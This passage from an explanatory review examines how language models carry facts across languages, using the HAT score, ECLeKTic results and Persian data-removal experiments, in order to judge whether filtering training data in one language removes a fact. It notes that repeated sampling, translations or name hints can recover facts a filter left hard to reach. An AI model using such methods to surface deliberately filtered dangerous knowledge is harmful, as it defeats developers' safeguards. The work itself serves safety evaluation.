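This model loses nothing between languages, yet its transfer score is only 67%. For a fact with a pass rate of 0.5 in both German and Korean, each answer is like a coin toss, so when the German answer is right, the Korean one is right only half the time. The transfer score counts the other half as failures to transfer, although the model is wrong just as often in German.

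As a model recalls facts more reliably, more of its pass rates approach 1, so its transfer score rises towards 100% even if transfer was always perfect.

### The HAT score

Bajpai and colleagues propose a Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, or HAT score, which gives every source pass rate between 0 and 1 the same weight, however many questions a model has at that level:

HAT score = 2 ∫ *g*(*s*) d*s*

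With perfect transfer, the integral of *s* from 0 to 1 is 1/2, and doubling it gives a score of 1.

Real data have too few questions at each pass rate to trace *g*(*s*) exactly. Bajpai and colleagues therefore fit a straight line through zero, *g*(*s*) = *ms*. The integral of *ms* is *m*/2, so the HAT score is just the slope *m*. If question *i* has pass rates *s*<sub>i</sub> and *t*<sub>i</sub> in the source and target languages, the best-fitting slope is

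*m* = Σ*s*<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>i</sub> ÷ Σ*s*<sub>i</sub>²

The HAT score divides a model's transfer score by the score it would get with perfect transfer, given how well it knows the facts in their source language. Suppose the source language is German, and a model's pass rates on three questions are 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 in German and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 in Korean. The HAT score is (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2² + 0.5² + 1.0²) = 1.02 ÷ 1.29, or about 0.79. The transfer score divides the same 1.02 by the sum of the German pass rates, 1.7, which gives 0.60. If transfer were perfect, the Korean pass rates would equal the German ones, and the transfer score would be 1.29 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.76. Dividing 0.60 by 0.76 gives the HAT score of 0.79.

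OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, show what difference this makes on ECLeKTic:

| Measure | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 18.0% | 25.4% |
| Transfer score | 53.5% | 61.0% |
| HAT score | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Most of the larger model's apparent improvement in transfer came from knowing the facts better in their source language. It does clearly better on the first two measures, but its HAT score is almost the same as the smaller model's, and the difference is well within the margin of error. When Bajpai and colleagues plotted pass rates in the target language against pass rates in the source language, the lines for the two models overlapped. Dividing the transfer scores by the HAT scores suggests that perfect transfer would have given the smaller model a score of about 67% and the larger one about 74%.

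The HAT score is based on a line through zero, which assumes that a model that never answers a question correctly in the source language never does so in the target language either. Real models sometimes do, but the ranking of models on ECLeKTic barely changed when Bajpai and colleagues tried a line that didn't have to pass through zero, or a flexible curve. A more serious limitation is that the score is uncertain for models that know few of the facts, because there is little data to fit the line to. The smallest Gemma 3 model's score could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.35 and 0.61. The score also doesn't distinguish transfer from direct reading. If a model read a fact in both German and Korean, its high Korean pass rate counts as good transfer.

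### How transfer changes with size

The four Gemma 3 models allow a comparison within one family, which avoids many differences in training method. On ECLeKTic they scored as follows, with 95% confidence intervals for the HAT score in brackets:

| Parameters | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Transfer score | HAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 5.4% | 4.6% | 32.1% | 0.48 (0.35–0.61) |
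| 4 billion | 11.5% | 9.6% | 45.8% | 0.56 (0.47–0.66) |
| 12 billion | 17.3% | 15.2% | 56.2% | 0.64 (0.57–0.71) |
| 27 billion | 26.3% | 19.8% | 58.8% | 0.64 (0.58–0.70) |

From the smallest model to the largest, target accuracy more than quadrupled, while the HAT score rose by about a third, with no gain between 12 and 27 billion parameters. In Google's own tests of the models after pretraining alone, reported in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), ECLeKTic scores rose even more steeply, from 4.69 to 24.4.

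The HAT score kept rising with size in the newer Gemma 4 family, from 0.52 for the smallest model to 0.69 for the largest, which has 31 billion parameters. In Qwen 3 it was 0.57 for the model with 4 billion parameters and 0.66 for the one with 30 billion. Together, these results suggest a slow increase with size. They don't establish a size at which the increase stops, although this series is flat at its end and Qwen 2.5 levelled off near 14 billion parameters.

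Bajpai and colleagues also stress that small models transfer facts between languages better than you would guess from their accuracy in the target languages. The smallest Gemma 3 model answers under 5% of questions correctly in those languages, mainly because it knows few of the facts in any language.

Even some of those correct answers may not involve transfer. The smallest model's target accuracy was about 85% of its source accuracy, even though its HAT score was only 0.48. This can happen when a model correctly answers questions in the target language that it usually gets wrong in the source language. Some ECLeKTic questions are also easy to guess. One is which country the radio station AFN Bremerhaven was located in. A model that knows Bremerhaven is a German city can answer this in any language without having read about the station.

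In the same four Gemma 3 models, the HAT score for school mathematics rose with model size from 0.48 to 0.95, a much larger gain than for facts. The score for the academic questions rose from 0.58 to 0.77, a gain of about a third, which is similar to the gain for facts. In the largest model, both scores were well above the 0.64 for facts, so tests of reasoning in many languages overstate how readily facts transfer, and therefore how hard it would be for a developer to filter them out.

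### Newer models and different training

To test whether transfer has improved over time, Bajpai and colleagues divided their 20 models by knowledge cutoff. Eight had a cutoff before January 2025 and twelve had a later one. They let a newer model join the older group if it fitted better there, since new models are not always more advanced. The median HAT score rose from 0.90 in the older group to 0.97 in the newer one for school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 for the academic questions. They found no such improvement on ECLeKTic and describe progress there as stalled.

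That description seems too strong. When they divided the models strictly by date, the median HAT score on ECLeKTic rose from 0.65 in the older group to 0.75 in the newer one, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. But this doesn't show that time made the difference, because the older group contains only models with downloadable weights, while most of the newer group are commercial Gemini and Claude models, which may be much larger.

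Comparisons within the Gemini family are a little more informative. Goldman and colleagues report that the transfer score rose from 65.0% in Gemini 2.0 Pro to 77.0% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bajpai and colleagues found a similar rise for the smaller Flash models, from 66% in version 2.5 to 78% in version 3, but the HAT score rose only from 0.82 to 0.85. Here too, the newer model mainly knew more in the source language.

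How a developer trains a model seems to matter more than its size. GPT-OSS 20B had a HAT score of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.66 for Qwen 3 30B. Claude Opus 4.7 also scored lower, at 0.74, although its target accuracy was two and a half times that of GPT-OSS 20B. Bajpai and colleagues attribute such differences to the choice of pretraining data and methods.

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* offers some support for this. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 17.2 on ECLeKTic, almost the same as the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, which scored 17.1. But pretraining is probably not the whole explanation, because the GPT-OSS models reason at length before they answer. Turning off such reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered its HAT score from 0.82 to 0.60.

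A language's script, or writing system, also makes a large difference for facts. Averaged over all 20 models, the HAT score on ECLeKTic was 0.79 when the source and target languages shared a script and 0.62 when they didn't. Script made little difference on the two skill benchmarks.

*Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) also found that models recall facts less well across scripts, testing five models with roughly 30 to 235 billion parameters. After allowing for how well each model reads the target language, it estimated that sharing a script raised the chance of a correct answer by about 12 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13 on MultiLoKo. Belonging to the same language family made no significant difference. Moving from the Qwen 3 model with 30 billion parameters to the one with 235 billion added only 3 to 4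 points, but this understates the benefit of size because it leaves out larger models' tendency to read better. Even so, the largest Qwen model answered 32.8% of ECLeKTic questions correctly when the scripts matched and 26.0% when they differed.

Such averages hide large differences between pairs of languages. Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer scores ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese facts asked about in Japanese to 100% for German facts asked about in Indonesian, although the benchmark has only 16 German questions.

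### More facts at the same rate of transfer

Even at a constant rate of transfer, larger models are a concern for developers who filter training data, because a larger model has more facts to transfer. The two GPT-OSS models transfer what they know about equally well, with nearly the same HAT score. But in an average target language (one the fact was not written in), the smaller model answers about 69 of the 384 ECLeKTic questions correctly, and the larger one about 98.

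Larger models will probably keep knowing more facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested how well 38 models could recall over 8,900 scholarly references. Recall improved with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text about a topic. Together, these explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within single families. Filtering reduces the amount of text about a topic, and this evidence suggests that a larger model could partly make up for that. However, the study measured how common whole topics were, not how many copies of one fact a model had read.

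Pass rates also matter for misuse, because a user can ask more than once. If a model gives the right answer in the target language on 30% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The user still has to recognise which answer is right, which may be easy for a name that can be looked up but much harder for a step in a laboratory procedure.

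The Gemma 3 results suggest that a developer who tests a filter on a small model will get a rough, somewhat low estimate of the share of known facts that a larger model will carry over to other languages. The small model gives a very poor estimate of the number of these facts, which more than quadrupled between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The developer would therefore also need to test the large model on the filtered facts, in the languages where the filter is most likely to have missed copies.

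Nobody had filtered the facts in ECLeKTic out of the training data in any language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removes facts in a controlled way, but it is not yet known whether the same pattern with model size would appear under that method.

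## What happens when a fact is removed from one language's training data?

ECLeKTic uses obscure facts, which a model is less likely to have read in the target language. Well-known facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, make transfer harder to test because people write about them in many languages. A model that knows these facts in English has mostly read them in Persian too, so its transfer score would be high even if it kept the two languages completely separate.

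To test whether the model learned such a fact from English, researchers have to delete it from the Persian text, train the model on what is left, and ask about the fact in Persian.

### What counting documents can show

Researchers who can search a model's training text can at least count how often a fact appears in each language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* for OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training text is public and mostly English. They tested the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages at many points during training, the last after about 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They estimated how common a fact was by counting the documents that contained both its subject, such as France, and its object, such as Paris.

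A fact's frequency mattered most. By the end of training, its logarithm had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance of a correct answer. The model also learned common facts early. It answered about 80% of the English questions correctly after 209 billion tokens and improved little after that.

But the model also got some rare facts right. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the document count that best separated correct answers from wrong ones, and looked at the correct answers below it. There were 238 in Korean and 209 in Arabic, but only 7 in English. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these answers to transfer from English, where the same facts were usually common. In support, they found that the model's representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for the rare facts it got wrong.

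This is plausible, but the counts don't establish it. A fact counted as rare in Korean if it appeared in fewer than about 402 documents, and only one correct Korean answer was above that cutoff. Almost every fact the model got right in Korean was therefore "rare", including any it had read in a few hundred Korean documents. Many of the answers were also easy to guess because they named a continent or a religion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that finding the causes would take controlled changes to the training text.

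### Removing 500 facts from Persian

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* describes an experiment of this kind at Linköping University. The researchers started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on about 187 billion tokens of English text and code. They then continued its pretraining on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with some English to keep it from losing what it had already learned.

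Their fact set, SIFT, has 25 facts for each of 20 relations, such as capital city, occupation and place of death. Of the 500 facts, 386 are about subjects known around the world and 114 are about subjects from Iran or the wider Persian-speaking world. The researchers chose subjects that appear often enough in Persian for their removal to matter, but avoided the most common ones. Removing every sentence that mentions Iran, China, Russia, Samsung or Microsoft would have cut the text by about 6%.

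They trained the English model on the full Persian text and on four altered versions of it:

- **Co-occurrence removal** deletes every sentence that names both the subject and the object of a fact, 0.6% of the text.
- **Subject removal** deletes every sentence that names the subject, 8.5% of the text.
- **Subject replacement** swaps those sentences for neutral ones that contain the subject's name but would be true of any person, city or other subject of the same type.
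- **Random removal** deletes 7.8% of the text, using only sentences that name none of the subjects or objects. This is a control for the effect of having less Persian to read.

To remove a fact, the researchers had to list the different ways of writing each name, such as "Picasso" for Pablo Picasso, and every correct answer. If they had listed only cosmology as Stephen Hawking's field, sentences linking him to physics would have stayed in the text.

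They wanted to measure how much it helps to have read a fact in English when the model has no other way to find the answer:

effect = P(correct in Persian | fact in the English text only) − P(correct in Persian | fact in neither text)

Subject removal gives an estimate of the first probability. Estimating the second would require an English model that had never read these facts. The researchers didn't have one, so they used two substitutes. One is chance, which is 20% because each question has five possible answers. The other is the English model's Persian score before it had read any Persian, which was 26.0%. The results below use 26.0% as the floor.

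### Why easy choices exaggerate transfer

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the fact. Suppose the question is where a Persian poet was born, and the choices are Shiraz, Vienna, Chicago, Tokyo and Lagos. A model that recognises the name as Persian will pick Shiraz.

The researchers therefore gave each fact a hard set and an easy set of wrong answers. The hard ones resemble the right answer. For an Iranian's birthplace, they are other large Iranian cities. For a country's capital, they include its largest city other than the capital and the capitals of its neighbours. The researchers drew the easy ones at random from the right answers to other facts with the same relation, such as birthplace.

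Every model did better with the easy choices, including the English model trained on no Persian. Of the Persian-related facts it got right in English, it also got 44.2% right in Persian with easy choices, but only 29.2% with hard ones. This model can hardly have transferred facts into Persian, so most of the difference must come from cues like the one in the poet example.

Hard answer choices make such cues less useful but don't eliminate them. Having choices also makes the test easier than real use, where someone asks an open question and the model has to produce the name itself.

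### How much Persian accuracy was left

| Training text | Persian accuracy, hard choices | Transfer score, hard choices | Persian accuracy, easy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 26.0% | 27.5% | 31.4% |
| Persian only | 35.0% | 39.0% | 43.8% |
| English, then full Persian text | 46.6% | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| English, then random removal | 47.2% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| English, then co-occurrence removal | 40.0% | 48.9% | 54.2% |
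| English, then subject removal | 32.4% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
| English, then subject replacement | 28.0% | 35.6% | 35.2% |

Random removal made almost no difference, so the losses in the other versions come from the missing facts. On hard choices, the full Persian text had raised accuracy 20.6 points above the floor, and subject removal took away 14.2 of those points. The remaining 6.4 points are 32 of the 500 questions, which is small given that sampling error alone could move each score by about 4 points in either direction.

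The losses were largest for facts that people tend to state in standard phrases. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 48% on which country a city is the capital of, and from 92% to 52% on continents. It barely learned places of death, even from the full Persian text.

The transfer score can be misleading without an intervention. After subject removal, the model knew about as much in English as it did with the full Persian text (51.6% against 52.6%), but its transfer score fell from 59.7% to 39.9%. About 20 points of the apparent transfer came from reading the facts in Persian.

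Even the 39.9% includes lucky guesses, since the English model scored 27.5% before it had read any Persian. Suppose a share *k* of the facts transfers and the model guesses the rest correctly 27.5% of the time. Then

*k* + 0.275 × (1 − *k*) = 0.399

which gives *k* ≈ 0.17, or about one fact in six. The real share may be higher, because some of the correct English answers were guesses too, and the model had no knowledge behind them to transfer.

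Some transfer probably did happen. After subject removal, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the questions it had got right in English and 24.4% of those it had got wrong. Before it had read any Persian, these figures were 27.5% and 24.1%. If the gap arose only because some facts were easier in both languages, it should have been similar before the model read any Persian.

The researchers call the transfer "very limited", which is fair in absolute terms. But the model trained only on Persian had read all of these facts in Persian and scored just 35.0%, 2.6 points more than the model that could have learned them only from English. So for a model this small, reading about a subject in English first helped nearly as much as reading about it only in Persian. The comparison isn't exact, because the model that started with English also had more training in total.

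Subject removal may also underestimate how much would transfer despite a real filter. It deletes everything about Einstein along with the fact in question, so the model never sees his name in Persian script and has to recognise it from the spelling. A filter aimed at one dangerous fact would leave many sentences that help a model connect the Persian name with the English one.

Subject replacement, which was meant to restore the names, lowered accuracy further, to 28.0%. But a sentence that is true of any person doesn't help a model work out which person it is about. When the researchers used questions instead of statements, accuracy was higher after subject replacement (31.1%) than after subject removal (28.2%), so the drop to 28.0% is weak evidence that seeing the name lowers accuracy. A filter that removes one fact but keeps other mentions of its subject would probably give a transfer score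 between the 39.9% for subject removal and the 48.9% for co-occurrence removal.

### Facts that survive without the sentences that state them

A developer might first try to delete each sentence that states the unwanted fact. Co-occurrence removal, which comes closest to this, left the model with 14.0 of the 20.6 points that the full Persian text had added. Transfer from English can't explain all 14.0 points, because the model scored 7.6 points lower after subject removal, even though its English knowledge was the same.

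Among the questions that the model got wrong in English, it still answered 30.1% correctly in Persian after co-occurrence removal, compared with 32.1% when it had read the full text and 24.4% after subject removal. The researchers suspect that the model learned these facts from the surrounding text. For example, an article might say in one sentence that Einstein moved to the United States and in the next that he died in Princeton. Co-occurrence removal keeps both sentences because neither contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton".

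Removing whole documents doesn't reliably solve this problem. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), researchers retrained a model without any of the documents labelled as evidence for 50 facts, and accuracy on those facts fell by only 9 points. It fell by 15 points when they instead removed the documents found by a keyword search, even though these included only 76% of the labelled ones. Some methods that estimate each document's influence on the model, including one related to the method Grosse and colleagues used, found documents whose removal lowered accuracy even more. But removing those documents also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points, partly because the model had learned from some of the removed documents what sort of answer such questions call for.

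In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) returned to an earlier stage of a model's training, changed the documents that seemed relevant to particular facts, and trained the model again from there. They similarly found that existing methods of identifying relevant documents don't fully explain which questions a model can answer.

To be sure a fact is gone, a developer may therefore have to remove most of the training text about its subject. In the Persian experiment, this deleted about 14 times as much text as co-occurrence removal, for only 437 subjects. The model would also miss all the harmless things it could have learned about those subjects.

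### Subjects that are rare in English

Transfer into Persian depended heavily on how often the English text had mentioned the subject. After subject removal, transfer scores were near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, and between 46% and 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Even for subjects with 1 to 10 million mentions, the score was only 51%, compared with 82% when the full Persian text was used.

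How often a subject appears in the English text also explains most of the difference between the two groups of facts. General subjects had a median of 196,000 mentions in the English text, and Persian-related ones had 284, although both were about equally common in Persian. After subject removal, the transfer score was 41.5% for general facts and 25.0% for Persian-related ones. Persian-related subjects that appear often in English text reached moderate scores, so how common a subject is seems to matter more than where it comes from.

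There is little evidence that a fact transfers only if its subject has at least 1,000 mentions. Almost all the subjects below that threshold are Persian-related, and after subject removal the model answered only 24 of the 114 Persian-related questions (21.1%) correctly in English. That is barely more than chance, so many of the 24 were probably lucky guesses. The transfer score of 25.0% means that the model got 6 of those 24 right in Persian.

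The model had therefore learned very little about these subjects that it could transfer. The threshold probably reflects how many mentions a small model needs to learn a fact at all. Smith and colleagues found that larger models recall more about topics equally common in the training text, so the threshold may well be lower for them. The researchers also counted every mention of a subject, and many of those mentions must have been in sentences unrelated to the fact.

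### Other languages and the opposite direction

Persian and English use different scripts, and Bandarkar and colleagues found that a difference in script makes it harder to recall facts across languages. Facts might carry over more easily between English and German, which share a script. The Linköping researchers did not test this, and they point out that each new language would need its own facts and test sentences, as well as difficult decisions by people who know the language well.

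They also tested transfer only from English into Persian. A developer with a good English filter and a poor Persian one would worry more about transfer from Persian into English. Zhang, Liao and Feng (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge*, found that the direction can matter. They continued pretraining models in new languages and tracked what the models learned about four cultures outside the English-speaking world. Knowledge moved both ways between English and other languages with a lot of training text. For languages with little text, it moved mainly into English. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because knowledge transfers more easily when it is more common in the training text. Facts about a culture are presumably more common in its own language, even when that language has little text overall.

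*Cross-Lingual Transfer Does Not Implicitly Occur by Jointly Pretraining on Multilingual Data* (2025) reports an experiment that seems at first to show no transfer between English and Hindi. The researchers trained small models from scratch on about 10 billion tokens of matching English and Hindi Wikipedia articles. They made one complete version of the Hindi text and four that left out more and more of the articles relevant to a set of questions. They replaced these with unrelated articles to keep the amount of Hindi constant. They then trained each model to answer questions in both languages.

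The Hindi scores did not fall as more articles were removed. The model with 200 million parameters answered 1.2% of the Hindi questions exactly right when trained on all the articles, and 1.3% when trained on the fewest. On four-option multiple-choice questions, its Hindi accuracy was 25.0% with all the articles and 27.9% with the fewest.

These models can't show whether facts transfer, because they hadn't learned the facts in English either. Even when trained on all the articles, the 200-million-parameter model answered 1.3% of the open English questions exactly right. It got 24.7% of the multiple-choice ones, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers saw similar scores in models of up to 1 billion parameters, and write that they "can not draw anything useful" from the open-question results. By comparison, the English model in the Persian experiment started at 55.2% on hard multiple-choice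 questions in English.

### Does a larger model transfer more?

All the models in the Persian experiment had 572 million parameters, so the experiment can't be used to compare sizes. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) compared models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters, trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic. They added 2,048 invented facts to the training text instead of removing real ones. One was that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in different wordings.

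They then estimated how much each appearance had helped. For English questions they fitted

accuracy = α + β<sub>en</sub> × (English appearances) + β<sub>ar</sub> × (Arabic appearances)

For English questions, the ratio β<sub>ar</sub> ÷ β<sub>en</sub> measures how much reading the fact once in Arabic helps, compared with reading it once in English. The average of this ratio and the equivalent one for Arabic questions was 0.9% for the smaller model and 5.9% for the larger one. So 1,000 appearances of a fact in one language helped the smaller model with questions in the other about as much as 9 appearances in the language of the question would have. For the larger model, the equivalent was 59 appearances.

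The uncertainty is too large to be confident that the score increases with model size, even though the larger model's score is six times the smaller one's. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller model runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, which includes the larger model's score. Gaber and colleagues trained each model only once, and they trained the larger one on about 19 times as much text.

The straight-line formula also fits poorly, because a model learns much more from the first few hundred appearances of a fact than from later ones. Gaber and colleagues got a better fit with a curve that allows for this, but they trust its estimates less because different combinations of its parameters can fit almost equally well. With the curve, the value of reading a fact in the other language was 0.15% for the smaller model and 0.09% for the larger, so the increase disappeared. Repeating the experiment enough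 times to settle the matter would take a lot of computing, since a single run of the larger model took at least 12,000 GPU hours.

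## Is a fact that fails to transfer missing, or only harder to reach?

When a model answers a question correctly in Hindi and wrongly in Hebrew, this counts as a failure in a transfer score. The model may be unable to access the fact when it reads Hebrew, or it may have the fact but hold it with less confidence, so it answers correctly on only some attempts. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) calls the first *biased* error and the second *unbiased* error. The difference matters for filtering because a user can get around low confidence by asking again.

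### Two ways to get a year wrong

Piratla and colleagues' main example is the question of when Kreeda Bharti was established. The answer, 1992, comes from an article that exists only in the Hindi Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gets it right in Hindi but often wrong in Hebrew. If the model didn't recognise the name outside Hindi, it would have to guess, and its answers could fall anywhere from antiquity to the present. If it were only less confident, its answers would cluster around 1992, perhaps within 30 years either way. The researchers sampled a hundred answers and found that those in other languages varied more than those in Hindi but still clustered, with an average close to the right year.

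One question is weak evidence. A model that knew nothing about Kreeda Bharti except that the name sounds Indian might guess years in the late twentieth century, and those guesses could average close to 1992 by luck.

The idea can be put more exactly. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that the model gives answer *i* in the source language. With unbiased error, its probability in the target language is

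*q*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>i</sub><sup>γ</sup> ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub><sup>γ</sup>

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. This flattens the probabilities but keeps the answers in the same order. Suppose that in Hindi the model gives the right answer 90% of the time and each of four wrong answers 2.5% of the time. With γ = 0.5, the right answer's probability in Hebrew is √0.9 ÷ (√0.9 + 4√0.025), or 60%. If the model is 99% sure in Hindi, the figure is 83%, and if it is only 50% sure, 33%. The right answer remains the most likely one each time. With biased error, some other answer is the most likely in Hebrew.

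If most errors are unbiased, taking the most common of many answers in each language should make the answers in the two languages match more often, whereas with biased errors it would only make them differ more consistently. The answers should also match more often on questions that the model answers very consistently in the source language.

### Combining ten answers

Piratla and colleagues tested this on five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They asked each ECLeKTic question ten times in every language and converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. They then measured the distance between the average answer in the source language and the average answer in the other eleven. The distance shrank steadily as they combined more answers. For about 90% of questions, it was eventually no larger than the normal distance between correct answers worded in different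 languages.

They did the same with about 2,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with answer options in a mixture of languages, and estimated that about 95% of cases were unbiased. Agreement between languages also rose with the model's confidence in the source language, as the theory predicts. In some of the remaining cases, they found translation errors, such as a question about the "Rock Basement" festival that had become one about the "Rock Cellar".

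These percentages measure only whether the model's answers agree across languages, so a question counts as unbiased even when the model tends towards the same wrong answer in all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only about 60% of ECLeKTic questions correctly in their source language, so shared mistakes could be common. The ECLeKTic estimate also pools answers from eleven target languages, so if the model can access a fact in ten of them, the estimate could miss that it can't in the eleventh.

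The results for questions whose answer is a year are more convincing, because the researchers could check the combined answers against the truth. Combining more answers raised accuracy in the target languages until, in three of four models, it no longer differed significantly from accuracy in the source language. But these questions make up only about 18% of ECLeKTic, or roughly 70 facts, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

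One result fits the theory badly. A model's temperature sets how much randomness goes into its choice of each word. At temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash should always give its most likely answer about Kreeda Bharti, which would be 1992 if the error were unbiased. It gave 1986 every time, while its answers at the normal temperature averaged 1991.7. Piratla and colleagues suspect that removing the randomness changes the text the model writes before its answer and so introduces a new error. That may be right, but it means the average of many answers can be more accurate than the answer the model gives at temperature zero, which a flattened distribution alone doesn't explain.

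They also tried a method that needs only one answer. They put the question to the model together with up to five translations of it, leaving out any in the script of the source language so as not to give the original wording away. Overall success rose in all five models:

| Model | Question alone | With five translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.2% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.3% | 55.6% |
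| GPT-5 mini | 29.0% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 54.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.7% | 35.7% |

In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cross-lingual gap fell from 10.9 points to 3.1, mostly because target accuracy rose. Piratla and colleagues read this as further support for unbiased error. I give it less weight than the repeated sampling because a translation also adds information. For example, it may spell a name in a way the model recognises better, which would help even if the error were biased.

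The gains also varied by language and were largest for facts from English and Chinese sources. When models were asked about Hebrew facts in Indonesian, or the reverse, overall success fell in four of six models, including from 46.6% to 31.0% in GPT-5. These figures are noisy because they come from only 60 questions. Still, a filter is more likely to miss copies in languages like these than in English, and the evidence that their facts are merely harder to reach, rather than missing, is weaker. Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusions to languages well represented in the training data.

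### Names and hints

Much of the difficulty seems to come from names. When Piratla and colleagues translated a question but kept its names as written in the source language, Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost. But the original spelling isn't always necessary. A question about the Indian hill Pavagadh was answered correctly in nearly every language tested, even though the researchers found the name on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

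Bandarkar and colleagues got a smaller effect from a similar change. They made three reasoning models begin their reasoning with the key name in its source language. This raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by an average of 2.1 points where the scripts differed and 0.5 points where they matched, compared with the same opening without the name. Training two models on a few hundred examples of careful reasoning about how a name might have been transliterated also brought modest gains. This training added no facts about the test questions, so the models must already have held the facts behind the answers they newly got right.

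Goldman and colleagues tested hints directly. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the ECLeKTic questions with increasing amounts of help:

| Help in the prompt | Transfer score | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 34.5% |
| Advice to use knowledge from other languages | 64.4% | 35.3% |
| Name of the source language | 70.0% | 41.4% |
| Source language and title of the Wikipedia article | 75.8% | 47.4% |
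| Text of the article in the source language | 96.0% | 94.3% |

General advice made no significant difference, but naming the language added nearly 8 points. The name of a language rarely reveals a fact, so this is good evidence that the model held some facts it had failed to produce.

The title is a more questionable hint because it sometimes contains the answer. For example, the question about Brad Pitt's dubbing voice is based on the German article about Tobias Meister, who is the answer. When the prompt includes the article's text, the model doesn't need to recall the fact, so the 96.0% shows only that it can read in one language and answer in another. The errors it makes without the text therefore come from failing to find the fact.

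### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

The same problem exists within a single language. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and having it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking four questions without the passage, and counted the fact as recalled only if the model answered each question correctly in most of eight attempts.

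The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages and could recall 63.3% of those it had stored. For popular pages, it had stored 99.5% of the facts and could recall 84.6% of those.

Size helped with storage more than with recall. The share of facts that the model had not stored and could not answer fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion. As the models grew, a larger share of their remaining errors concerned facts they had stored. This resembles the pattern on ECLeKTic, where larger models know many more facts but transfer only a slightly larger share of them. Calderon and colleagues did not compare languages, so this is only an analogy,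 but it is plausible because a question in Korean is further from the German passage a model read than any question in German would be.

In smaller models, a fact that fails to transfer may actually be missing in the second language. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, a 572-million-parameter model could not give the right answer in Persian for most facts it had learned in English, even with five answers to choose from.

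### Reasoning before answering

If a fact is stored but hard to reach, letting the model write out some reasoning first might help, even when there is nothing to work out. Besides raising the HAT score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning improved the other two measures that Bajpai and colleagues report for it on ECLeKTic:

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Target accuracy | 29.4% | 44.5% |
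| Cross-lingual gap | 13.3 points | 6.4 points |
| HAT score | 0.60 | 0.82 |

Source accuracy, which is target accuracy plus the gap, rose from 42.7% to 50.9%. So reasoning helped in both languages, but nearly twice as much in the target language. In the newer Gemini 3 Flash, a little reasoning produced most of the gain, with the HAT score rising from 0.74 with minimal reasoning to 0.84 at the low setting and 0.85 at the default.

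Bajpai and colleagues checked whether the model translates the question into English and then answers it. They didn't see it translate whole questions, although about 95% of its reasoning was in English whatever the language of the question. Its reasoning was 15–20% longer when the question was in the target language, and they think the model uses some of that extra reasoning to get from one language to the other.

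Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why reasoning helps with simple facts in *Thinking to Recall*. They sampled up to 100 answers per question from three models, with reasoning on and off, and counted a question as solved if any answer was right. The advantage of reasoning persisted up to 100 attempts and often grew, and in one case reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions solved. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, this gap should have eventually closed as the number of attempts increased.

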